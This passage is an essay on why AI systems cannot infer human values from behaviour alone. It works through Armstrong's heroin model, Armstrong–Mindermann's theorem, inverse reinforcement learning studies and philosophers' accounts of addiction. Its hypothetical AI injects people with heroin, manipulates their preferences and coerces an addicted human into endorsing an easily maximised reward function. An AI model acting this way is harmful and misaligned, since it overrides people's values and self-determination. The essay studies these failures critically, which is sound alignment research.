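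Leaving the human alone scores exactly 1, because all five surviving utilities agree about that case. The AI now does the right thing, although it has the same information about human reactions as the AI that forced heroin on people. This result does not depend much on the prior. With a uniform prior over all 25 utilities, forcing would score 0 and leaving the human alone would still score 1.

The AI could not have discovered the right assumption by watching more people. It would predict desperate seeking after an injection and moderate avoidance otherwise, whether it assumed that humans are rational and have compound utilities or that injections overwrite their values. Armstrong pointed out that any human behaviour is compatible with perfect rationality if the AI considers complicated enough utilities, and he later helped prove a more general result of this kind. In the model, the correct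 assumption comes from Armstrong, who stipulated what the injection does.

### A constant that behaviour does not reveal

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the AI's decision to inject does not follow even if the human is rational. The human never chooses whether the AI injects them, so their later behaviour cannot distinguish a compound utility function from one that is identical except that every outcome after a forced injection is worth 1,000 less. Under both, the human desperately seeks heroin after an injection and moderately avoids it without one.

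The AI's decision depends entirely on this constant. If the forced case is worth $c$ less than Armstrong's scale implies, forcing scores $2 - c$ and leaving the human alone still scores 1. The AI injects if $c = 0$ but not if $c$ is above 1, and at $c = 1{,}000$ forcing scores $-998$, which the AI would treat as a catastrophe. The commenter concluded that the AI's behaviour is undefined unless its prior includes a belief about $c$.

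Armstrong agreed that utility functions need a common scale to be compared, and wondered whether the same procedure might also give one to the two branches of a compound utility. The commenter suggested looking at what people do to bring about or prevent the forced case. Suppose the human can influence some event that always accompanies the injection. A rational human who is better off in the forced case will try to make the event happen, and one who is worse off will try to stop it.

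This is a sensible place to look for the constant. Someone who sees the AI approaching with a syringe and runs away has given evidence against the injection, and it would be strange to let their later craving cancel it. Armstrong's model leaves out all such evidence because the human can respond only after the AI has acted. A real person who avoids heroin is usually trying to avoid both the drug and addiction, so their avoidance is also evidence about the addicted life. But in the compound utility, it counts only as evidence about heroin for people who have not had the injection.

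The commenter also proposed that if people make no effort either way, the AI should treat the two cases as equally good. That seems riskier, because a sleeping patient makes no effort to avoid a syringe, and neither does someone who doesn't know what is in it. An AI that treated the two cases as equally good would also have no reason to avoid injecting people, so any small side benefit could lead it to inject them.

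Armstrong then explained that his scale came from first setting up the problem in terms of reward signals, where the AI could estimate the size of a reward from how the human behaved afterwards. Desperate seeking after an injection therefore counted as evidence that the forced case was worth more. The commenter asked why strong seeking should be evidence of high reward with heroin when it could equally be evidence of negative reward without it. Armstrong replied, "That's a good point".

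The commenter was right, because how hard someone works for a dose shows, at best, how much better off they expect to be with it than without it. The second use in the two-period example of rational addiction had the same limitation. Armstrong's scale hides the problem by scoring indifference to heroin as 0 for both an addicted person and an unaddicted one, as if the two had to be equally well off. His argument shows that an AI will inject people with heroin if it assumes they are rational and also treats how strongly they seek the drug as a measure of how well off they are. It doesn't show that the first assumption is enough. The second is an easy mistake to build into a system, and people's behaviour after the injection would never expose it.

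The constant also offers a way to protect the AI's initial view that heroin is bad. In Armstrong's model, that view is a belief about people's attitudes, and observations of heroin users override it. Suppose the AI instead believed that people lose 5 points by being in the forced case, whatever they do there. It would then score forcing at −3 and leave people alone, however many desperate heroin users it observed, because their behaviour has no bearing on the constant. For the same reason, observing behaviour could not correct the AI if it had the constant wrong. An AI that began with an equally firm belief that people lose 5 points by being vaccinated would keep that belief whatever vaccinated people did.

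### Did the AI manipulate the human?

Armstrong described the AI as behaving as if it manipulated people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The AI's model doesn't represent this as manipulation, because in that model the human always had a compound utility, and the AI chooses the case in which that utility scores higher. Someone who knows that the injection overwrites what people value would describe the same action as replacing the human's preferences with more convenient ones.

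The commenter thought this description was misleading. Heroin users might want twice as much heroin as the AI could supply, which would make their preferences harder to satisfy. They would still seek the drug strongly, so an AI that treated seeking as evidence of reward might give it to them anyway. If the AI's goal were to give people preferences that are easy to satisfy, it would do better to make them want the speed of light to be above 100 metres per second, which it already is.

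Armstrong answered that a person does seem easier to satisfy after exchanging hard-to-satisfy preferences, such as those about art and meaning, for a single desire for heroin. He also thought heroin was only the first step towards something more extreme. Once the human was addicted, the AI could name any reward function, ask whether it was the human's true one, and offer heroin for a yes. If the AI assumed that the human was rational and that the heroin was too brief a pleasure to explain the answer, it would take the yes as genuine. It could then adopt whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

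Both of them have described possible faults, but the two would lead to different behaviour. An AI that reads seeking as reward will look for ways to make people want things desperately, whether or not it can supply them, while one that tries to make preferences easy to satisfy will look for ways to make people want very little. Armstrong's small model cannot distinguish these aims, because it contains only one drug and the AI has plenty of it.

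### Preferences within a state and between states

Economists met the same unknown constant when they tried to compare families of different sizes. In 1979 Robert Pollak and Terence Wales distinguished conditional preferences from unconditional ones. A family's conditional preferences rank the goods it could buy, given the number of children it has. Its unconditional preferences rank combinations of goods and children. Spending records show how a family with three children divides its money between food, rent and shoes, so they are evidence of conditional preferences. But how much more income this family needs to be as well off as a childless couple depends partly on how the parents feel about having three children, and they may spend their money the same way whether or not they are happy to have the third.

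Economists call the answer to the government's question an equivalence scale, and they have proposed many. *Welfare comparisons* mentions a list of thirty-four. Citing Pollak and Wales, it attributes the variety to a difficulty in the concept itself rather than to statistical problems, so collecting more receipts would not reduce the number.

Parents usually have some say in whether to have a third child, so their decision is some evidence of an unconditional preference. The same is true of a first use of heroin in Becker and Murphy's model. But the human in Armstrong's model has no say in the injection. Both attitudes in the compound utility are conditional, one on having had the injection and the other on not having had it, and the AI wrongly compared them as if they were unconditional.

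It might seem that the AI could get round this simply by asking people to choose between the two states. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argue that even this would not be enough without further assumptions. (Botond Kőszegi also co-wrote the present-bias model of smoking.) They imagine a woman whose well-being depends both on what she gets and on what else she could have had. Her utilities are in the order

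$$u(\text{death} \mid \{\text{death}\}) > u(\text{cake} \mid \{\text{cake, death}\}) > u(\text{death} \mid \{\text{cake, death}\}),$$

where the braces contain the options open to her. She will choose cake over a painful early death whenever she can. But she is happiest when death is unavoidable.

Suppose someone offers her a choice between a situation where death is the only option and one where she can have death or cake. She will pick the one with cake. This does not show that the situation with cake is better for her, because she wanted to have no way to avoid death, and the offer itself gave her one. Any more elaborate way of asking her would have the same defect.

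In a later paper, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove a general version of the point. They write $h(x \mid X)$ for how happy a person is with option $x$ when the available options are $X$, and they assume that the person always chooses the option that makes them happiest. Take any record of choices, however long, and any situation $Z$ that appears in it. There is always some function $h$ that explains every choice in the record and makes $Z$ the best situation to be in. To see why, start with any $h$ that explains the choices and add the same number $K$ to every option in $Z$:

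$$h'(x \mid Z) = h(x \mid Z) + K.$$

The ranking of options within $Z$ is unchanged, so the person makes the same choices as before. If $K$ is large enough, $Z$ becomes the best situation. The commenter who subtracted 1,000 from the forced case did the same thing in reverse.

Kőszegi and Rabin think revealed preference is a powerful method and that the extra assumptions it needs are usually mild. The most common is that someone's happiness with an outcome does not depend on which other outcomes were available. This assumption is good enough for most purchases. It also rules out the woman who prefers unavoidable painful death, a possibility that they, like everyone else, do not take seriously.

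The assumption that a rational person's preferences stay the same across situations does not help with heroin, because it applies only when the same outcome is available in both situations. If an economist counts a dose of heroin as the same outcome before and after the injection, a rational person who avoids the dose beforehand and seeks it afterwards violates the assumption. The economist can restore consistency by treating a dose for an addicted person as a different outcome from a dose for someone who is not addicted. But then the two situations have no outcome in common, and the assumption implies nothing about which is better. To judge that, the economist needs a further premise about what addiction does to people.

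Kőszegi and Rabin's argument also weakens a conclusion from the economics of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer treat people's choices among menus as evidence of their welfare. If someone keeps sweets in the house when they could have only apples, they infer that the person would be no better off with only the apples. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that the person might be happier without the sweets but refuse to remove them because that would mean admitting weakness. Similarly, a heroin user who refuses to sign a commitment contract might not want the restriction, or might want it but be ashamed to ask for it.

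### Drugs that leave the same record

Other comments on Armstrong's post include cases that can test these ideas. One commenter did not see why the human in the model was irrational, since it seems reasonable to avoid heroin unless you are already addicted. Another imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own severe withdrawal symptoms. There is no benefit to starting it, but anyone already exposed to it has good reason to keep taking it. Another comment mentions a drug that people enjoy much more than they expected to.

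The table gives illustrative levels of well-being for these two drugs, along with a third that does lasting harm.

| | Never exposed | Exposed, gets more | Exposed, gets none | Effect of exposure if supply continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that only relieves its own withdrawal | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Drug that is unexpectedly enjoyable | 10 | 18 | 10 | +8 |
| Drug that does lasting harm | 10 | 6 | −2 | −4 |

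Someone who has been exposed to any of these drugs gains 8 from getting more, so they seek it equally hard. Someone who has not been exposed might moderately avoid all three, either because the drug offers them nothing or because they are wrong about how much they would enjoy it. Armstrong's AI would see the same behaviour in each case and would want to force the drug on people every time. But exposure raises well-being only in the case of the enjoyable drug. (Even there, the person might object to having had no say.)

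With the withdrawal drug, the AI correctly assumes that people are rational but still makes the wrong decision. Exposure to the drug at best leaves the person at 10, where they started, and they fall to 2 if the supply ever fails. A drug with worse withdrawal would make people seek it even harder, so an AI that interpreted drug-seeking as a sign of reward would be more likely to force it on them. The AI makes the mistake the commenter identified, taking a large difference between having the drug and not having it as a sign that life with the drug is good.

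Armstrong's correction also has a limit in this case. He replaced the assumption of rationality with the assumption that an injection causes people to seek the drug whatever they value, so an observer should ignore the seeking. For the withdrawal drug, this gives the right answer about the first dose, since the AI leaves people alone. It would give the wrong answer about the second, because an exposed person who is desperately looking for the drug would be 8 points better off with it. A doctor who ignored the seeking and relied on the patient's earlier avoidance would refuse a dose the patient badly needed. This problem doesn't arise in Armstrong's model because the AI makes only one decision. For an AI that also had to decide how to treat people who were already addicted, the seeking would be useful evidence about whether the next dose would help, though not about whether the first one had.

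The discussion of the post also includes a harmless case with the same structure. An AI gives someone a single sock, and the person then looks for another to go with it, which they would never have done without the gift. As with heroin, the AI's action caused the person to want more of the same thing, yet nobody would say the gift corrupted their values. An observer who disregarded all behaviour that an AI had caused would have to disregard this search too.

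Part of the difference is that the person with the sock has the same general aims as before, such as having warm feet, and the gift has changed only what would serve those aims. But something similar is arguably true of the withdrawal drug, since the exposed person has always wanted to avoid pain and the drug has become the way to do it. So an intervention can leave a person's underlying aims unchanged and still be harmful.

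A more useful difference is that the person can throw the sock away. This returns them to where they began, apart from a moment's trouble, so the gift can hardly have made them worse off. If they look for a matching sock instead, they have chosen to keep the sock and search rather than go back to having no sock. Because they have chosen between the two states, an observer who accepts ordinary assumptions about welfare can put a limit on the missing constant. Someone who has been injected with heroin has no equivalent option. They can refuse the next dose, but that leads to withdrawal and craving and does not return them to the life they had before the injection.

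## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality

The AI in the heroin model left people alone only after Armstrong told it what an injection does to them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a more capable AI could not work this out from behaviour alone, however much it observed. The AI has to infer both what people want and how well they pursue it, and different combinations of the two can always explain the same behaviour.

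### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as a policy, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. A planner is whatever turns the person's reward function into that policy, so it contains all their good sense, biases and weaknesses. If $p$ is the planner and $R$ the reward function, the policy is

$$\pi = p(R).$$

The AI is assumed to know the human's behaviour $\pi$ perfectly, and only has to infer the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$ from it. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if together they produce $\pi$.

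By their Theorem 1, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. Someone who always chooses heroin over a meal may love heroin and choose well, or hate heroin and choose terribly. They may even care only about stamps and take heroin for reasons unrelated to stamps. All three accounts predict the same choices.

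The theorem also shows that any planner that can produce the observed policy does so under some reward function. An AI that assumes a particular kind of rationality will therefore usually find values that fit the behaviour, so finding them does not confirm the assumption. Noisy rationality, the assumption behind the softmax rule, is especially hard to refute. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is noisily optimal for some reward function.

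Researchers already knew that even a rational person's choices only partly reveal their rewards. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the behaviour of a noisily rational person reveals their reward function only up to a potential, a function that assigns a number to each state. Changing these numbers shifts reward between earlier and later moments without changing the best plan. The extra pleasure and harm that cancelled out in Becker and Murphy's model are an example, where the potential is proportional to the stock of past use.

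Not knowing how rational someone is makes their values harder to infer. If an AI knows that a person is rational, it can remove much of the ambiguity about their values by watching them in many different environments. If it doesn't know how the person turns values into choices, watching them in more environments may not help, because they could do anything in the next one.

The possible losses are large. Suppose an AI can either inject a person or leave them alone, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. If the AI picks one option, that option may be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Flipping a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Watching people cannot rule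 out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what they do.

### Why simple explanations do not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An AI could do the same and reject the stamp collector as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. They then construct three compatible pairs that are absurd but very simple, which they call degenerate.

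| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything | They value nothing and follow a fixed script |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | They want exactly what they do and never make a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | They hate everything they do and always choose the worst |

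Suppose the simplest compatible pair has a program a million bits long. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more bits. A few more bits turn the policy into any pair in the table. If these steps add 200 bits in total, each degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,000,200 bits, which makes it almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

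Simplicity also fails to separate a person's values from their exact opposite. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R).$$

The reversed pair produces the same behaviour and takes only two extra minus signs to describe. An AI that settled on it would predict the person perfectly but work against everything they wanted.

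Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which the conversions are short. Someone could design a language that describes the true pair in one character, but only if they already knew that pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, since the fixed script with no values runs about as fast as the policy itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9). They argue that a reasonable pair must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it must explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and their judgements about their own values vary even with the order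 of questions, so a reasonable pair contains information about the judge as well as the person judged. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for reading values off behaviour. This is weaker evidence, because a simple rule can be hard to find.

Simplicity does not pick out the reasonable pair, whether or not the conjecture is true. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the reasonable pair were only 20 bits longer than a degenerate one, it would be about a million times less probable. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable pair still ties with the degenerate pairs and with its own reverse.

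People nevertheless judge each other's values and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, because observation cannot supply them. An AI also needs some normative assumptions to infer people's values, and it must get them from another source.

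### When an injection overrides a person's values

The same ambiguity arises when the AI's own actions change what people do. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider interventions such as drug injections, propaganda and coercive brain surgery. The AI can leave a person alone to pursue their ordinary reward function $R$, or it can make them behave as if they were pursuing a substitute chosen by the AI, $R^a$. With heroin, $R$ favours avoiding the drug and $R^a$ favours getting it.

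The AI considers two planners, one in which the person is always rational and one in which an injection makes them seek heroin regardless of their values. It also considers two sets of values, one that stays the same after the injection and one that switches to $R^a$. Three of the four combinations fit the person's behaviour. The exception is a rational person with unchanged values, who would go on avoiding heroin after the injection.

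| Behaviour after the injection | Values after the injection | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Heroin | They now want heroin and pursue it well |
| Seeks heroin regardless | Heroin | The drug controls their behaviour, which happens to serve their new values |
| Seeks heroin regardless | The same as before | The drug has overridden their values |

The AI in the heroin model started with the assumption in the top row. Only the assumption in the bottom row implies that the injection overrode what the person valued, and nothing in the person's behaviour is evidence for it over the other two.

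Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret, which is how far an action falls short of the best action available. An AI overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret by that reward function. Suppose a person would score 60 by their ordinary values if left alone and 10 if injected with an addictive drug. The injection then has a regret of 50, so it counts as overriding. If the injection changed their values along with their behaviour, they may score very well by their new values, and the injection need not count as overriding.

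This definition lacks a neutral default. Suppose the person is a little irrational and scores only 50 when left alone, but would score 60 if the AI operated on their brain to make them pursue their ordinary values perfectly. Leaving them alone then has a regret of 10, while the operation has none. By this definition, respecting a heroin user's refusal of treatment could count as overriding their values, while forcing perfect self-control on them would not. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

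An AI may also choose to override people when it thinks their values have probably not switched. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability it gives to the possibility that the intervention changes the person's values to $R^a$. The expected score for intervening is

$$\varepsilon\, V^{*}_{R^a} + (1-\varepsilon)\, V^{\pi^a}_{R},$$

where $V^{*}_{R^a}$ is the best possible score by the substitute values and $V^{\pi^a}_{R}$ is how well the new behaviour serves the ordinary ones. Suppose that the person is rational, that $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and that the AI can choose between heroin and a milder change, which would make the person want a slightly easier version of the life they already lead.

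| AI's action | Score if values stay the same (99%) | Score if values switch (1%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Inject heroin | 10 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Make them want an easier life | 59.8 | 100 | 60.2 |

The AI chooses the easier life. The person's ordinary values are hard to satisfy, so even a 1% chance of complete satisfaction is worth a small loss by those values. Heroin would cause too great a loss to be worthwhile on this scale. But if satisfying the desire for heroin were worth more than about 5,030 instead of 100, the AI would inject the person with it. The choice depends on the value of a satisfied craving relative to that of an ordinary life, the constant that behaviour left undetermined in the heroin model. More observation would not reduce the 1% either, because the competing explanations predict the same behaviour.

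### Telling the AI which mistakes people make

Researchers have tried to give AIs more realistic assumptions about people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes adding details to the model of human behaviour by hand from learning that model from data. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) took the first approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An AI that treats errors as random noise may predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

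Their model allows for false beliefs and a form of present bias called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away shrinks by a factor of $1/(1+kd)$. Suppose $k$ is 1. A doughnut gives Alice a reward of 10 at once and −9 one step later. A meal at a vegetarian café gives her 2 at once and 6 one step later. Three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café, she values the doughnut at $10/4 - 9/5 = 0.7$ and the meal at $2/6 + 6/7 \approx 1.2$, so she sets off for the café. When she passes the doughnut shop, she values the doughnut at $10 - 9/2 = 5.5$ and the meal at about 2.2, so she goes in.

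Alice is naive about her present bias, in Gruber and Köszegi's sense. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. If she knows which restaurants are open, her detour is good evidence that she prefers the café, since it would be hard to explain otherwise.

In one test, the AI saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, with a detour on the way to the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model that did not allow for present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The first inference is the kind we would want for a reluctant smoker, whose occasional efforts to avoid cigarettes may reveal more than their smoking does. But 0.59 is not very confident, and it rises if the AI's prior gives less weight to random noise, so the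 result depends partly on the prior.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) inferred a preference for the café. The researchers treat this as agreement with the model, but it is hardly distinguishable from an even split. Even clear agreement with human judges could show only that the AI shares their normative assumptions, not that those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to comparison with human judgments.

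Theorem 1 does not apply to their model because the model considers only a few planners. A person in it can have false beliefs, discount hyperbolically or act noisily, but cannot follow a fixed script or try to do badly. The model also treats the undiscounted rewards as the person's preferences, much as Gruber and Köszegi do in their welfare calculations. These normative assumptions suit a smoker who struggles with temptation better than they suit someone injected with heroin, because the model gives each option a fixed utility and cannot represent a drug that changes what the next dose is worth.

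A bias can make it easier to infer what people want if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their route does not show which they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But an observer who assumed the optimist was rational might conclude that they did not mind falling in.

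### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner as well as the rewards. They trained a neural network on simulated people moving around grids with rewards in some squares. Some of these people were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or subject to temptation. The researchers then measured how much of the true reward an optimal planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

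| How the AI modelled the planner | Share of the maximum reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the two successful learning methods recovered 86.9% and 86.2%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imprecise planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases. That conclusion seems a little harsh, since the exact calculation did badly when the simulated people were noisy and averaged only 71.9% across all the simulated people.

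The bottom row of the table shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without a starting point, the AI could not distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its opposite. It still predicted behaviour best. When the simulated person was optimal and the researchers rearranged the walls, it predicted 72% of the moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. An engineer who chose between these systems by predictive accuracy would pick the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

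Both successful methods assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that people are close to optimal, which is in dispute when someone is addicted. The other needs some tasks in which researchers already know what the person wants. Economists sometimes make a comparable assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work that treats a player's reward as 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, which makes the player's beliefs easier to infer. Researchers might similarly learn how a heroin user plans a bus journey, where the goal is obvious. But someone who plans journeys sensibly may not choose sensibly about heroin during a craving, so the assumption that planning stays the same across tasks could fail for the drug choices researchers need to interpret.

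### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Any model of human behaviour will be wrong in some respects. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for the standard models, even small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred values.

Suppose a drug gives a person 100 units of pleasure now and 110 units of harm in the next period. If their discount factor is 0.90, starting is worth $100 - 0.90 \times 110 = 1$, so they start. An AI knows the size of the pleasure but thinks the person's discount factor is 0.92. It concludes from their choice that the harm is below $100/0.92$, or about 108.7, and that starting is good for them. But with a discount factor of 0.92, the true harm makes starting worth $100 - 0.92 \times 110 = -1.2$. The small error about patience reverses the answer because the large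 pleasure and the large harm almost cancel.

Skalse and Abate show that this can happen however close the two discount factors are. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1. For some reward functions, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor leads to a distance of about 0.5 or more, so the inferred values have little to do with the real ones. They prove the same for errors in the AI's beliefs about what each action leads to. Slight inaccuracies in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors. A wrong rationality parameter in the softmax rule doesn't cause this problem, because it rescales the rewards without changing their ranking.

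These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid them. Most everyday choices probably do not involve such close cancellation. Addictive drugs are more worrying because they often combine a large immediate reward with large later harm. Buprenorphine patients also discounted the future more steeply when they were short of the drug, so an AI that used one discount factor for such a patient would be wrong for at least part of the day. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

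### Watching someone who is still learning

All these methods assume that a person's behaviour has settled, but people often do not yet know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an AI can infer from the choices of someone who is still finding out, such as a person who tries many kinds of film before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most.

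What an AI can infer from someone's choices depends on how that person learns. A no-regret learner's average shortfall from the best action shrinks to zero over time. An AI can do almost as well as this learner by assuming that their latest choice is best, but it cannot learn how much they value the other options. Suppose someone always picks heroin over a meal. Heroin may be worth 1 to them and the meal 0, or both may be worth 0.5, and always picking heroin is optimal in both cases. If the AI guesses values halfway between these, its error will stay the same however long it watches.

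Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result for a learner who chooses by the softmax rule and whose reward estimates become accurate over time. This learner still sometimes chooses inferior options, but chooses the worst ones least often. If the AI knows the rationality parameter, it can use these frequencies to estimate the whole reward function, up to the usual additive constant. It is still an open question whether similar guarantees hold for predicting this learner's best action or choice probabilities.

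Both kinds of learner make the normative assumption that experience brings people's choices closer to their values. That is sensible for films, but a person who tries heroin may also experiment at first and choose it almost every time a year later. An AI using either model would treat the later choices as more reliable, although the drug has influenced them far more.

Earlier experiments suggest that the choices people make while learning can reveal values that their settled choices don't. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine a person with two buttons that each deliver an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows that the buttons are equivalent has no reason to prefer either, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they want. A learner who gets an apple will tend to press the same button again if they like it, and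 to switch if they wanted a banana.

The AI has to take into account that the person is learning. In one simulation, Giles and Chan gave it 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4%. When the AI wrongly assumed that a learner's behaviour was not changing, the probability of the right function ended up barely above 4%. Errors about how the person learned mattered less. With one type of learner, the AI still gave the right function a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong settings for how the person learned.

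Giles and Chan also tested reward functions that differ only by a potential, so that a learner behaves identically under all of them once it has finished learning. In some runs, an AI watching the learner became almost certain which one was correct. It could do this because it knew that the learner began by expecting no reward from any action, so changes in behaviour showed whether each result had been better or worse than expected. Someone's first reactions to a drug might also help show how good or bad the drugged state is for them, but the AI would have to assume that they learn normally from the experience. If Bernheim and Rangel are right that addictive drugs exaggerate the brain's forecasts of pleasure, the AI would mistake that exaggeration for a high reward.

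## Which of a person's preferences should count

Suppose an observer knew all of a person's preferences, both before and after someone injected them with heroin. The person wanted to avoid the drug before the injection and wants it more than anything else afterwards. Learning more about either preference would not settle which one the observer should act on. Decision theory offers little help here. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that expected utility theory places no limits on which preferences are acceptable. Some philosophers and economists have given authority to the preferences a person endorses, others to preferences about their life as a whole, and others to those they would have if they knew all the facts. Another option is to discard any preference that a drug produced.

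### Desires that people want to have

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt noticed that people have desires about their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and may even make sure that he can't. He has a second-order desire, a desire to have (or not to have) another desire, but he lacks what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

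Frankfurt then describes three men with the same physical addiction who always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. When he takes the drug anyway, he can sensibly say that the force that moved him was not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it began to fade. The third man, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he does not care which of his desires moves him. All three might leave the same record of purchases. Sripada (2017) notes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do but differ in whether their drug-taking expresses who they are.

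Frankfurt was writing about free will and responsibility, and applying his account to welfare takes three premises. The first is that people can have second-order volitions, meaning that they can want one of their desires, rather than another, to move them. The second is that wanting this makes that desire more truly their own. The third is that what is good for a person depends on the desires that are most truly theirs. Frankfurt argued for the first two premises but not the third, and his remark that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought, is a reason to be wary of the third. Still, the conclusion is attractive. It implies that an observer should help the unwilling addict to abstain, however often he buys the drug, and should not assume that the willing addict wants the same help.

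Gary Watson attacked the second premise in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding one to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Someone might want heroin, want not to want it, and want to stop worrying about what they want, and it isn't clear why the more complicated desires should have authority over the simplest. Frankfurt had already argued that a person can commit themselves to a desire so decisively that no question remains about whether they want to want it. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment is what matters. If commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as staying sober, and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary.

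Watson proposes separating what people value from what they merely desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing nothing good in doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and aims that they would say make up a good life if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. An observer who accepted this would judge whether a heroin user values heroin by what the user thinks of it when calm.

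Watson acknowledged that some desires temporarily influence a person's judgement of what is good, and drugs and alcohol can do so too. If the influence passes, the observer can wait and ask again. But suppose an injection permanently makes a person want heroin, want to want it, and sincerely judge, whenever they are calm, that a life with heroin is the best one open to them. This person is a willing addict by Frankfurt's test and values heroin by Watson's.

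In a footnote, Frankfurt discusses a similar case in which someone deliberately makes another person a willing addict. He thinks both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people may both be fully responsible for turning on a light if they flick separate switches at the same moment and either switch would have been enough. That may be right about responsibility, but as a rule about welfare it has the ugly consequence that anyone who wanted to inject an unwilling person could make the injection acceptable by choosing a stronger drug that changed the victim's judgement as well as their cravings. Some of the Parkinson's patients on dopamine agonists come close to this case.

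### Preferences about a life as a whole

Derek Parfit approached the problem by asking what it means for someone's life to go well. One family of theories holds that a life goes better the more the person's desires are fulfilled. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), he tests these theories on an unusual drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, although it would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You never have to wait, because the person who injected you provides ample supplies. The injections give no pleasure and have no unpleasant effects, and you spend the rest of each day exactly as you would have done anyway. (In the terms psychologists use for real drugs, this is wanting without liking.)

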